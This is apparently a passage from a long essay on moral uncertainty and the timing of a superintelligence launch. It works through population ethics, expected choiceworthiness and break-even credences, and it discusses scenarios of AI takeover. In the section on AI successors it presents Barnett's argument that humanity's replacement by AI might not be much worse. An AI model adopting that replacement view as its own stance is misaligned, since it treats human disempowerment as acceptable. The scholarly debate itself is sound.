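In the running example, the future would then shrink from 7 × 10¹⁵ to 7 × 10¹² life-years, and a one-year delay would gain only 3.5 × 10¹⁰. People alive today would lose more than that, about 7.5 × 10¹⁰ life-years. In such a dangerous world they could no longer expect to live 1,400 more years, so each would lose 9 or 10 years to the delay instead of 23, but there are 8 billion of them. If a totalist adds this loss to the gain, immediate launch is better than waiting a year.

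This reversal assumes that long-lived people don't take the place of others. If the Earth can support only so many people, each death makes room for a birth. A totalist would then see little loss in the deaths that a delay causes, and would still prefer to wait.

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, turns persistent risk into a general challenge to astronomical estimates. In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

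v(1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand.

Suppose we can reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, but not the risk in later centuries. The gain is fv, whatever the risk is. Halving a risk of 20% is worth no more than halving a risk of 2%, because the higher risk gives us more to prevent but leaves less of a future to protect. Removing this century's risk entirely is worth one extra century. People who think extinction is likely often take its likelihood as a reason to regard preventing it as astronomically valuable, but Thorstad argues that a high risk counts against that view.

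He also tries more favourable assumptions. If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from now, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is still worth less than five of today's centuries. The same cut would be worth about 50,000 if the risk were only 0.2%, but extinction would then be unlikely. For a pessimist about the risk, growth alone therefore adds little to the value of reducing it. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2024) also argues that correcting errors in common calculations brings the value of reducing the risk well below leading estimates.

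The way out he takes most seriously is the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. (The paper's text gives 160, but its table and formula give 16.) If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity will almost certainly die out before it reaches safety. The hypothesis therefore supports astronomical stakes only if the danger is brief and the world afterwards is very safe.

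Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect this. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail on how wisdom would reduce the risk by so much. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, since extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that the worst risks come from new technology rather than consumption, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. Countries also have an incentive to leave the spending to others.

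He deliberately leaves out the argument most relevant to choosing a launch date, that AI itself could end the dangerous period. Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could help to prevent wars and counter new bioweapons, and McAleese assumes that it could eliminate all later risks. If they are right, a successful launch would bring the low risk that astronomical estimates depend on. But neither shows that it would, and a million years of safety is a lot to expect of any technology.

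*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, questions the annual risk of 1 in 1,000. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this estimate, which comes from his colleague Nicholas Stern, is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds both equally credible should average the expected survival times, 1,000 years at Stern's risk and 10,000 at Ng's, rather than the risks themselves. The result is 5,500 years, the same as for a constant annual risk of about 1 in 5,500. The reply also quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to be nearly sure either that humans will survive for a billion years or that they won't.

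The same averaging restores the totalist case for delay. Suppose we are 99% sure that the risk will stay at 1 in 1,000 a year, and assign a 1% chance to the million-year future. A one-year delay then gains about 3.9 × 10¹¹ life-years on average, twice what living people lose in the running example. Nine-tenths of that gain comes from the 1% chance. Persistent risk is therefore a strong objection if we are certain of it, but a much weaker one if we are merely confident. Critics can fairly answer that the case for delay then depends on a future that will probably never happen.

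### Would AI successors fill the future?

The discussion so far has assumed that extinction would leave the future empty. In *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett objects that this fits an asteroid strike much better than an AI takeover. An asteroid might leave no civilization behind, whereas AI systems that killed or displaced humanity could build their own, perhaps spreading to other stars. A totalist has no reason to prefer humans to other beings whose lives are equally good, so Barnett suspects that many people who defend delay on utilitarian grounds are actually motivated by attachment to the human species.

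He still thinks it would be terrible for the people alive at the time if AI killed them. But each generation dies and the next replaces it anyway, and he doubts that replacement by AI would be much worse from an impartial point of view. He accepts that a totalist could argue for delay by claiming that AI systems will not be conscious or that their future will contain immense suffering, but he objects that the standard argument rarely defends either premise.

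How much this weakens the case for delay depends on k, the value of the AI future as a fraction of the value of the future that humans would have had. Delay protects only the difference, 1 − k. If k is one half, the gain from a one-year delay in the running example falls from 3.5 × 10¹³ life-years to 1.75 × 10¹³, which is still about 90 times what living people lose. The gain equals the loss when k is about 99.5%. If k is above 1, a totalist should want less delay, because delay makes the better future less likely. If the AI future contains more suffering than happiness, k is negative and the case for delay becomes stronger.

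One commenter objected that Barnett had offered no evidence that an AI civilization would have comparable value to a human one, and that calling the alternative speciesist merely shifts the burden of proof. Barnett answered that an AI civilization might be far worse or far better than a human one, and that we should suspend judgement until we know more.

But a totalist choosing a launch date still needs an average value of k. If there is an 80% chance that the AI successors feel nothing and a 20% chance that their future is four times as good as ours, the average is 0.8 and delay is still better. If that future would instead be ten times as good, the average is 2, and delay loses as much as it would gain if k were zero. Whether delay is better therefore depends on guesses about the best case that no data support.

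Other commenters argued that AI systems would not care about what humans care about, whereas our descendants will share our genes and much of our culture. Barnett replied that developers will train AI systems on human data, so we shouldn't picture them as arbitrary minds, and that judging their future by human values assumes what he is disputing. He is right that a totalist should ask how much well-being a future contains, whoever's values it reflects. But the values of those in control may largely determine how much well-being that is. Greaves and MacAskill expect an AI that takes over to create a vast workforce, because workers are useful for almost any goal. How those workers fare would depend on the AI's goals, and it might have no interest in their welfare.

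A critic of the earlier post *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* thought that the kind of beings in the future could matter much more than their number. He also expected that other humans who reflect on their values might reach conclusions similar to his, which is some reason to prefer human control. This is a reasonable argument for delay, but it relies on what he would value on reflection rather than on a simple total of well-being.

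Anyone who relies on the largest estimates of the number of future lives also has trouble dismissing Barnett by arguing that AI cannot be conscious. The 10⁴⁵ lives in a digital Milky Way have value only if digital minds can have lives worth living. If they can, the minds that replace us might too. The running example avoids this problem because all its future people are biological, but it also has vastly less at stake.

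### When a pause makes things worse

A delay might also raise the risk it is meant to lower. McAleese describes one way this could happen, which he calls a hardware overhang. While developers hold back, chips keep getting better and cheaper, so by the time work resumes, many more groups can afford to build a superintelligence, including some without the money for safety staff. Competition between them could be fiercer, and agreements would be harder to reach. Slowing hardware progress as well might prevent this. A war or a collapse in international relations during the pause could also destroy the cooperation a safe launch needs.

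Suppose a one-year pause lowers the risk by half a percentage point if it goes well and raises it by half a point if it backfires. With a 40% chance of backfiring, the pause lowers the risk by a tenth of a point on average, which gains an expected 7 × 10¹² life-years in the running example. With a 60% chance, it loses the same amount. If backfiring would instead raise the risk by two points, a 20% chance of it would cancel the expected benefit.

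Two totalists could easily disagree by that much about the chance of failure, since no one has ever paused AI development worldwide. Raising that chance from 40% to 60% changes the result by 1.4 × 10¹³ life-years, over 70 times what people alive today lose from the delay itself. A larger future increases both the possible gain and the possible loss. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, the same shift turns an expected gain of 10²¹ lives into an expected loss of 10²¹.

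## Why does expected choiceworthiness favour the theory with more at stake?

In the running example, the gain from a one-year delay on the totalist view is about 180 times the loss to people alive today. Someone unsure between the two views has to decide how much weight to give that ratio. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness gives it full weight, because the rule treats uncertainty about moral theories the same way as uncertainty about facts.

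### Moral doubt and ordinary doubt

MacAskill and Ord defend this with the case of Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that it is wrong to eat an animal that is a person, but she doesn't know whether chickens are persons. She may be unsure what chickens can experience, which is a factual question, or which experiences make an animal a person, which is a moral question. Suppose she can't tell which of these her doubt is about. If only factual doubt called for caution, she would have to find out before ordering dinner, and finding out could be worth a great deal of effort. MacAskill and Ord find that bizarre. What she should eat seems to depend on how likely it is that eating chicken is wrong and how wrong it would be, whether her doubt is factual or moral.

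It can make sense to give probabilities to moral claims, even though moral truths, if there are any, are usually thought to hold necessarily. Mathematical truths are necessary too, yet someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π should give it a 1 in 10 chance of being 7, and so should pay up to $1 for a bet that pays $10 if it is.

Another of their cases shows why the size of the stakes matters as well as the credences. Susan, a doctor, has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. The whole dose would give the human 50 units of welfare or the chimpanzee 100, and half a dose would give each of them 49. Susan thinks there is a 50% chance that a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's and a 50% chance that it doesn't count at all. Splitting the dose is slightly worse than the best option on both theories, so a method that always follows one of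 them will never recommend it. But giving the whole dose to one patient risks a terrible mistake. Expected choiceworthiness is 73.5 for splitting the dose and 50 for giving it all to either patient.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson thinks such reasoning fails when only a person's own good is involved. In his example, Bob knows that he doesn't enjoy beautiful art, but he thinks it possible, though unlikely, that appreciating it is good for him anyway. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake if he walks past a free gallery. MacAskill and Ord reply that a visit would take time Bob could spend on something he enjoys. They think that if he had two equally long routes home and one went past great architecture, he should take that one.

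Their main claim is conditional on how we should handle factual risk. They treat averaging as the standard there, and conclude that it should also be the standard for moral risk. If a more cautious rule turned out to be right for factual risk, they would use it for moral risk too.

### Why a large enough future decides the choice

Greaves and Ord apply the rule to a choice between a safe and a risky option. The risky option is certain to make everyone alive slightly better off, but it raises the chance that no later generation will exist. Launching superintelligence now is similar, but it also endangers the people it is supposed to benefit. On the person-affecting view, that danger and the benefit combine into one figure, which doesn't depend on how many people might live later.

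Suppose n people have lived so far, counting the dead as well as the living, with average well-being a. The risky option raises that average by ε and adds p to the probability of extinction. If humanity survives, N more people will live, with average well-being d, which is above zero. On totalism, the safe option is better by

pNd − nε

Each additional future person adds pd to this stake, so it grows without limit as N grows.

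Greaves and Ord state that the rival theories' stakes in favour of the risky option have a finite bound. They don't derive it, but it follows from the theories' formulas:

- On the person-affecting view, the risky option is better by nε, however large N is.
- On averagism, the value of any outcome lies between the lowest and the highest of a, a + ε and d. The two options can't differ by more than the gap between those levels.
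- On variable-value views, extra people add less and less value. The value of an outcome is its average well-being, or some increasing function of it, multiplied by a number that rises with population but never passes a ceiling. Both factors stay within fixed limits, so their product does too.

Now let c be the credence in totalism. For each rival theory i, let cᵢ be the credence in it, kᵢ its exchange rate (how many totalist units one of its units is worth) and Bᵢ the most by which it can favour the risky option. Adding up cᵢkᵢBᵢ for all the rivals gives a fixed number K. The safe option's lead in expected choiceworthiness is then at least

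c(pNd − nε) − K

which is above zero whenever

N > (nε + K/c) / (pd)

The right-hand side doesn't contain N, so for any credence in totalism above zero and any fixed exchange rates, the safe option scores higher once the population is large enough. Dividing the credence by a thousand multiplies the population needed by at most a thousand.

The table applies this to the one-year delay in the running example. All remaining credence goes to the person-affecting view, and both theories give the same value to a year of life for someone already alive. A positive number means the rule favours delay.

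| Future people if humanity survives | Credence in totalism 1 in 1,000 | Credence in totalism 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | −1.4 × 10¹¹ | −1.9 × 10¹¹ |
| 10¹⁶ | +4.8 × 10¹² | −1.8 × 10¹¹ |
| 10¹⁸ | +5.0 × 10¹⁴ | +3.1 × 10¹¹ |
| 10²⁴ | +5.0 × 10²⁰ | +5.0 × 10¹⁷ |

Greaves and Ord find the same pattern when the choice is whether to add one person whose life is worth living but below average. According to averagism this makes things worse, but by less and less as the existing population grows, because one person hardly changes the average of billions. The gain according to totalism stays the same. Someone who divides their credence between the two theories and maximizes expected value will therefore tend to follow averagism when the population is small and totalism when it is large. Oddly, this is the reverse of variable-value views, which philosophers designed to agree with totalism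 about small populations and with averagism about large ones.

### What the theorem leaves out

The proof assumes that the exchange rates stay fixed as the future grows, so its result may not hold for a method that gives each totalist unit less weight when more people are at stake.

The proof also covers only theories that measure how much better one outcome is than another. It leaves out theories that merely rank outcomes, theories that leave some pairs unranked, and theories whose rankings are cyclic. Greaves and Ord call their restrictions serious and admit that they have very little idea how to handle the general case.

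A result about what happens as a population grows towards infinity also doesn't show whether any real population is large enough. A rough calculation by Greaves and Ord suggests that the real future population may well be large enough, if a living person's well-being has the same value under both theories.

### Views that totalism doesn't overpower

A theory is an exception to the theorem only if it favours the risky option by an amount that grows without limit as the threatened population grows. Greaves and Ord knew of only one partial exception among serious theories, the critical-level views. On these views, adding a person makes the world better only if that person's well-being is above some level α, which may be higher than the level at which life becomes worth living. An outcome's value is its total well-being minus α for every person in it. Totalism is the special case in which α is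 zero.

Credence in several critical-level views works like credence in a single one with an averaged level. Take a 40% credence in totalism and a 10% credence in a view with level α. If T is total well-being and M the number of people, together they contribute

0.4T + 0.1(T − αM) = 0.5(T − (α/5)M)

which is what a 50% credence in a view with level α/5 would contribute. If α is 20, the combined level is 4, and a large future in which people average 10 still counts in favour of safety. With the two credences swapped, the combined level is 16 and the same future counts against it. Greaves and Ord expect future lives to be better than any plausible combined level, but the direction in which swamping works depends on that expectation.

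Views that give extra weight to suffering are a more serious exception. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) describes the Asymmetry as the view that we ought to avoid creating bad lives but are not required to create good ones. A moderate relative gives good lives some weight, but less than equally bad ones. In the master's thesis *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, Rozendal (2019) points out that such views meet Greaves and Ord's condition for an exception. If a fixed share of future people have terrible lives, twice as many people means twice as much suffering.

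Suppose the good lives in the future contain 10 units of well-being for every 5 units of ill-being in the bad ones. For a totalist, the balance is +5. Rozendal considers a view on which bad lives weigh ten times as much as good ones. If good lives count a tenth as much as they do for a totalist, the balance is 1 − 5 = −4. If instead bad lives count ten times as much as they do for a totalist, it is 10 − 50 = −40. As the future grows, maximising expected choiceworthiness favours preventing extinction only if totalism has more than 44% of the credence divided between the two theories on the first scale, or more than 89% on the second.

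A larger population multiplies the stakes on both sides equally, so it can't settle a disagreement of this kind, and the exchange rate now matters a great deal. But the person-affecting view still has little influence, because the interests of people alive today still shrink relative to the stakes on the other two theories, whichever of those prevails.

A stricter view would count future suffering in full and future happiness not at all. On a simple sum, any future with bad lives would be worse than an empty one. Rozendal sets such views aside as implausible. People drawn to the Asymmetry need not accept them either, since a complete theory can include it in more than one way. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* draws on a working paper in which he argues that the Asymmetry does not support anti-natalism, the view that bringing people into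 existence is wrong.

Doubt about whether the future will be good on balance can matter even if we give suffering no special weight. The preprint *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) finds that if this doubt is deep enough, reducing extinction risk is less cost-effective than donating to some global health charities.

### The Effective Repugnant Conclusion

Totalism implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and the rule can commit even people who mostly reject totalism to a version of it. Greaves and Ord call this the Effective Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very happy people, some enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living ranks higher in expected value.

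The rule implies this only for someone whose combined critical level is zero. For anyone else, it does so only if lives in the larger population are slightly above that level. Greaves and Ord doubt that this helps much, because the level may be very close to zero and a high level creates other problems.

They do think the new conclusion is easier to accept than the original. Most rival theories rank the happy population only modestly higher, while the difference under totalism has no limit, so the size of the stakes partly explains the ranking. Still, the conclusion holds for any credence in totalism above zero, and they concede that it gives a much better reason to reject the rule than the extinction case does.

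### Is this fanaticism?

In Pascal's mugging, a case that Greaves and Ord adapt from Bostrom, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any finite benefit you name in return. However small the chance that he is telling the truth, some promised benefit is large enough to give the exchange a positive expected value. Handing over the wallet still seems foolish. Philosophers call a rule fanatical if tiny probabilities of enormous stakes can determine what it recommends.

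Greaves and Ord accept that some cases of overpowering count against the rule. For example, nobody should set cats on fire because of a tiny credence that doing so is extremely good. But they compare the extinction case to home insurance, which is sensible to buy even though the chance of ever making a claim is well under 1%. An honest enquirer should probably give totalism and other critical-level views a credence of at least 1%, since a sizeable minority of specialists accepts totalism. The advice isn't repugnant either, because most people already think extinction would be very bad, and the rule at most overturns mild preferences the other way.

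The point about credence also applies to AI. The point about mild preferences holds only for a short delay. In the running example, a one-year delay reduces living people's expected life-years by about 2%, or closer to 0.2% with a realistic death rate. A 20-year delay reduces them by a third, and someone who objects to a loss that large has more than a mild preference.

MacAskill and Ord give a different answer to the charge of fanaticism. They consider a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, so that anyone with even the slightest credence in it would have to refuse to lie to save ten lives. Another theory might make it infinitely wrong not to save them, and then the expected value of lying would be undefined. They argue that infinite or astronomical stakes cause the same problem when we are uncertain about facts, and that whatever solves it there should also solve it for moral uncertainty.

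Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts that the solutions carry over so easily. In one example, a person is 99.999% sure of a moderate theory on which option A scores 10 and option B 5. On the other theory, A scores 5 and B scores a million. The rule selects B, by about 15 to 10, although the person is almost certain that A is better.

Greater aversion to risk could reverse this. If we pass the scores through a curve that flattens out at 100 and then average them, A wins by about 10 to 5. But Baker argues that someone who is unsure about morality should also be unsure whether so much aversion to risk is right. As B's score on the second theory rises, the stake keeps growing under the original rule but barely changes under the risk-averse one, so averaging the two rules would bring the swamping back at a higher level. Baker acknowledges that we have no agreed theory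 for choosing between such rules, so this argument challenges the risk-averse solution but does not refute it.

Another proposal from decision theory is to ignore possibilities that we know to be false, even if we can't give them a probability of exactly zero. That may deal with the mugger, but it doesn't let us ignore totalism because, as Baker says, we don't know that totalism is false. He concludes that fanaticism makes maximizing expected choiceworthiness considerably less plausible relative to rivals such as My Favorite Theory.

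This is a good reason to doubt that the rule holds in every case, but a weaker reason to ignore a 10% credence in totalism, which is ten thousand times the credence in Baker's example. Greaves and Ord hold that a case like Pascal's mugging supports only a limited change to the rule, one that affects extreme cases but not decisions like buying insurance. Someone who accepts that kind of change would still have to give totalism a lot of weight at a credence of 10%.

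### When the chance of making a difference is tiny

Even with a substantial credence in totalism, the chance that a delay does any good may be small, because the delay must also prevent an extinction that would otherwise have happened. In the running example, the probability of that is 0.5%, so a 10% credence in totalism gives a combined probability of 1 in 2,000, which is still comparable to the risks people insure against.

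*Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, and infers that the case for protecting the future doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. But this is the chance of a long future, not the chance that one decision brings it about. Multiplying by the 5% figure reduces the combined probability to 1 in 40,000, which is far lower than the usual chance of a house fire claim but far higher than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging.

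An employee who signs a statement in favour of slowing AI has a much smaller chance of making a difference, but this alone doesn't make signing fanatical. If the signature has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a delay, it also has only a one-in-a-million chance of causing the harms of that delay to living people. The expected benefits and harms of the delay shrink by the same factor, so whichever was larger remains larger. Only a harm that signing is certain to cause, such as damage to the employee's career, could be weighed against a tiny chance of a huge benefit, as in Pascal's mugging.

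The insurance reply does fail if people alive today would certainly lose from a delay that hardly reduces the risk. Suppose a year's delay lowered the chance of extinction by only one in a billion. People alive today would lose about 2.4 × 10¹¹ expected life-years. If 10²⁴ people could live in the future for a century each, a 10% credence in totalism would still give the delay an expected gain of 10¹⁶ life-years, about 40,000 times the loss. The credence in totalism is moderate, but the chance that totalism is true and the delay prevents extinction is one in ten billion. A larger future population would justify the same sacrifice at an even lower probability.

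One could ignore all probabilities below some cut-off and still support a delay that lowers the risk by half a percentage point. But Baker lists several objections to cut-offs. For example, a lottery that almost certainly pays a penny and otherwise brings doom would count as a certain penny if the chance of doom were small enough.

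## How little credence in totalism is enough to favour delay?

If someone divides their credence between totalism and the person-affecting view and maximizes expected choiceworthiness, there is usually a break-even credence in totalism at which delay and immediate launch have the same expected choiceworthiness. Above that credence the rule favours delay, and below it the rule favours launching now. To calculate it, we need the two stakes from the running example and a way to put them in the same units.

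### A year of life as the common unit

Totalism and the person-affecting view agree about every choice that affects only people who already exist. Greaves and Ord therefore suggest giving a unit of well-being for an existing person the same value on both theories. Under this common-ground scaling, a life-year for someone alive today counts equally on both theories in the running example.

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) compares two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts only humans and one that counts all sentient creatures. Suppose that on the second version an animal's life has half the value of a human's. A world of 100 humans is worth 100 on both versions. If we add 800 animals, it is still worth 100 on the first but 500 on the second. The total is higher on the second version because more creatures count, and it would be strange to conclude that humans matter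 less on it. Similarly, a totalist who also counts future people has no reason to count living people for less.

Greaves and Ord require the two theories to agree on all the ratios between differences in value, as well as on which options are better, within the class of choices they share. Our two theories meet this requirement because both value ten extra years for one living person as much as one extra year for each of ten living people. Setting the value of a single life-year equal on both theories therefore fixes the whole scale. If the person-affecting view instead gave less weight to the later years of a long life, the scale would depend on which year we chose to match.

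### The formula

Let C be the number of expected life-years that people alive today lose through a delay, after subtracting what they gain from a safer launch. Let B be the expected gain in life-years for future people. On the person-affecting view, the delay is worth −C. On totalism it is worth B − C, because a totalist counts the living as well. With a credence of c in totalism and 1 − c in the person-affecting view, the delay's lead in expected choiceworthiness is

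c(B − C) + (1 − c)(−C) = cB − C

so delay is better whenever

c > C / B

The loss to living people counts in full whichever theory is true, but the gain to future people counts only if totalism is true. A 10% credence in totalism therefore has the same effect as certainty that a future person's life-year is worth a tenth of a living person's. If a delay makes living people better off, C is negative and both theories favour waiting, so the case for delay requires no credence in totalism.

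### Greaves and Ord's two cases

Greaves and Ord consider a case with the same future as the running example. People alive today can lower the probability of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if each gives up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being. For 7 billion living people, the sacrifice is equivalent to 7 million whole lives. The expected gain is a hundred-thousandth of 7 × 10¹³ future lives, or 700 million.

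On totalism, the sacrifice has a net gain of 693 million lives, 99 times the loss of 7 million on the person-affecting view. Greaves and Ord conclude that the rule favours the sacrifice if credence in totalism is more than about 1% of credence in person-affecting theories. The formula gives the same answer, since 7 million divided by 700 million is 1%.

In their other case, humanity could settle 100,000 planets, each for 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. First, people on Earth would have to accept a quality of life 10% lower for a century. The loss is equivalent to 10 years of life for Earth's whole population and the gain to a billion years, so the break-even credence is 1 in 100 million.

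Greaves and Ord say that totalism would still prevail, at any remotely reasonable credences, if there were only 10 colonies and each lasted only 1,000 years. This slightly overstates the case. The gain would then be 500 years against a loss of 10 years, so the break-even credence would be 2%, above the 1% they suggest elsewhere as a minimum credence for totalism and related views.

### The three launch dates

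Launching superintelligence a year later would cost people alive today about 270 times as much as the sacrifice in Greaves and Ord's first case. But it would lower the risk by half a percentage point, 500 times as much as in their case. The break-even credence is therefore about half of theirs:

1.86 × 10¹¹ / 3.5 × 10¹³ = 0.53%

The next table shows how each delay compares with launching now, in expected life-years, for several credences in totalism.

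| Credence in totalism | Delay of 1 year | Delay of 20 years | Best of the three dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | −4.6 × 10¹⁰ | −1.6 × 10¹² | Now |
| 0.65% | +4.1 × 10¹⁰ | −4.9 × 10¹¹ | After 1 year |
| 1% | +1.6 × 10¹¹ | +1.1 × 10¹² | After 20 years |
| 10% | +3.3 × 10¹² | +4.2 × 10¹³ | After 20 years |

Launching now is best if credence in totalism is below 0.53%, the one-year delay is best between 0.53% and 0.78%, and the 20-year delay is best above that. The middle range is narrow because the life-years lost for each percentage point of risk removed don't rise much as the delay gets longer. In the first year, living people lose 3.7 × 10¹¹ life-years per percentage point. Over the next 19 years, they lose an average of 5.4 × 10¹¹ per point, which is less than 50% more.

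If any launch date were possible, the best delay would be about 16 years at a 1% credence in totalism, 39 years at 2% and nearly a century at 10%. These figures ignore other threats to humanity. With the background risk that McAleese considers, from engineered pandemics and other new technologies, the best delay is eight or nine years at 1% and about 32 years at 10%, which is almost as long as the roughly 35 years that is best for someone certain of totalism.

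These thresholds assume that all remaining credence goes to the person-affecting view. If some of it goes elsewhere, a one-year delay is favoured when the ratio of credence in totalism to credence in the person-affecting view is higher than about 1 to 187. Greaves and Ord point out that a theory on which all options are equally good has no influence, however probable it is. Suppose someone has 90% credence in such a theory, 9.9% in the person-affecting view and 0.1% in totalism. The ratio is 1 to 99, so the rule favours the delay, even though this person's credence in totalism is well below 0.53%.

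### Changing the assumptions

The break-even credence for a one-year delay depends heavily on three guesses: how large the future will be, how much safer the delay makes the launch, and how long people will live after a successful launch. The table shows the effect of changing one guess at a time.

| Assumption | Life-years lost per living person | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | 23 | 0.53% |
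| **Size of the future** | | |
| 10,000 years on Earth | 23 | 53% |
| 100,000 years on Earth | 23 | 5.3% |
| 10¹⁸ future lives | 23 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 10²⁴ future lives | 23 | 1 in 2.7 trillion |
| **Fall in risk from a year's delay** | | |
| 0.01 percentage points | 30 | 34% |
| 0.1 percentage points | 29 | 3.3% |
| 1 percentage point | 16 | 0.19% |
| 2 percentage points | 2.8 | 0.016% |
| **Life expectancy after launch** | | |
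| 60 years | 0.05 | 0.001% |
| 200 years | 2.5 | 0.06% |
| 10,000 years | 172 | 3.9% |

The size of the future affects the break-even credence most, because estimates of that size differ most. MacAskill and colleagues write that even a very small credence in totalism will decide almost any choice that affects humanity's long-term future. But part of their evidence is a cautious estimate of 10 to 20 trillion expected future people, based on a one-in-ten chance that humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species. With that estimate, the break-even credence for the one-year delay is between 2% and 4%. That is low, but many people who reject totalism might have a lower credence in it. MacAskill and colleagues add that any real chance of settling space would make the number of future people much higher.

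The more a delay reduces risk, the less credence in totalism is needed to favour it, because it protects more of the future and living people lose less. If a year's delay cut the risk by more than about 2.2 percentage points, living people would gain from it, and no credence in totalism would be needed.

A life expectancy above 1,400 years barely changes the best launch date for living people, but it raises the credence in totalism needed to favour delay, because they lose more by waiting. If the new medicine raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, each person would lose about 19 days from a one-year delay, and almost any credence in totalism would justify waiting.

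The figure of 0.53% is too high because the example uses an exaggerated death rate. At a realistic rate of 0.8% a year, the break-even credence is about 0.05%.

Other considerations raise the break-even credence. If we include the background risk from other dangers, as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) does, and use McAleese's figures for it, a year's delay raises the chance of survival by a little over 0.4 percentage points instead of 0.5, which brings the break-even credence to about 0.6%.

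*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* contends that replacement by AI would not be an astronomical loss. If that is right, the break-even credence would rise much further. If the AI successors' future were worth half as much as ours, B would halve and the break-even credence would be 1.1%. If it were worth 90% as much, the break-even credence would be 5.3%. Someone with a 10% credence in totalism would stop favouring the one-year delay if the successors' future were worth about 95% as much as ours, compared with 99.5% for a convinced totalist.

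The effects of less favourable guesses also multiply. If humanity has only 100,000 years ahead of it and a year's delay lowers the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, the break-even credence is 33%. The harm to living people is then a third of the expected benefit, which is not negligible. The usual argument for delay, as *The standard case for delaying AI* sums it up, treats this harm as negligible compared with the importance of preventing an existential catastrophe.

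### When certainty in totalism is not enough

If B is smaller than C, the break-even credence is above 100%, and even a convinced totalist should launch now rather than wait a year. In the running example, this happens when the expected future contains fewer than 3.7 × 10¹³ life-years. A steady population of 8 billion would take about 4,700 years to live that many.

If the future is short because of a constant risk of extinction, living people also have less to lose by waiting, and the reversal happens at a little over 3,000 years. Both figures assume, as before, that long-lived people don't take up room that other people would have filled.

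Thorstad's argument about persistent risk would lead us to expect a future of a few thousand years if the risk stays at around 1 in 1,000 a year or slightly lower. Someone who is 99% sure of a 1 in 1,000 annual risk, and gives the million-year future a 1% chance, would still favour the one-year delay if they were certain of totalism. But their break-even credence in totalism would be about 48% if living people lose as much as in the running example, and about 20% if we allow for living people's shorter lives in the dangerous world. With a 10% credence in totalism, they should therefore launch now. Doubts about how long the future will last can change the decision of someone unsure about totalism even when they wouldn't change a totalist's.

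### How much safety a year must buy

We can also fix the credence and ask how much a year's delay must lower the risk to be worthwhile. In the running example, the risk starts at 10%.

| Credence in totalism | Smallest fall in risk that justifies a year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2 percentage points |
| 0.1% | 1.3 |
| 1% | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.034 |
| 50% | 0.007 |
| 100% | 0.003 |

A 10% credence in totalism is enough to favour delay if a year of safety research lowers the risk from 10% to just under 9.97%. That is a reduction of about one part in 300, while the running example assumes one part in 20. With the realistic death rate, a fall of about 0.01 percentage points would be enough.

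Even a convinced totalist would favour delay only if it cut the risk from AI by at least about 1 in 29,000, far more than the 1 in a million that would make up for the lost time alone.

One participant in the online debate about delay said that people who favour speed use a much stricter rule, under which we should slow AI down only if each year of delay lowers the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. In the running example, someone who applied exactly that rule would be acting as if their credence in totalism were 0.19%. With the realistic death rate, lowering the risk by about 0.65 points per year of delay would be enough to make delay worthwhile for living people alone, so the rule would be too strict even for someone certain of the person-affecting view.

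People disagree about whether a year's delay would lower the risk by 0.03 points. In another exchange, one commenter thought that a well-timed pause of five years or less could easily cut the risk by a huge amount, while another doubted that even a long delay would reduce it by more than a tiny amount. A 10% credence in totalism is enough to favour delay if "tiny" means 0.1 points a year, but not if it means 0.01.

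A commenter who gives substantial weight to both moral views reached the opposite conclusion from the running example. He favours speed because he sees a clear benefit to living people and only a weak, speculative long-term case for delay. But for someone who maximizes expected choiceworthiness, an uncertain gain that averages 3.5 × 10¹³ life-years is worth as much as a certain gain of that size. His argument works under this rule only if the doubts bring the average close to zero. They could, because he also thinks we can't tell whether accelerating AI does harm in the long run.

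### A different scale, or a pause that backfires

The ratio C/B is only as good as the scale behind it. Suppose each life-year on the person-affecting view is worth s life-years on totalism, instead of one. The break-even credence becomes

sC / (B + (s − 1)C)

which in the running example is about 5% if s is 10, and 35% if s is 100. Someone with a 10% credence in totalism would wait a year in the first case and launch now in the second, while agreeing with every factual estimate in the example. Nothing in the formula tells us that s should be 1. That comes from the argument about common ground, and people who reject that argument can reject the figure of 0.53% with it.

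The formula also assumes that a delay makes extinction less likely. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. People might conclude that an early pause was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. An exemption for national security could move the work into military projects that are less open and perhaps less competent at safety research. Some countries might sign an agreement and secretly violate it.

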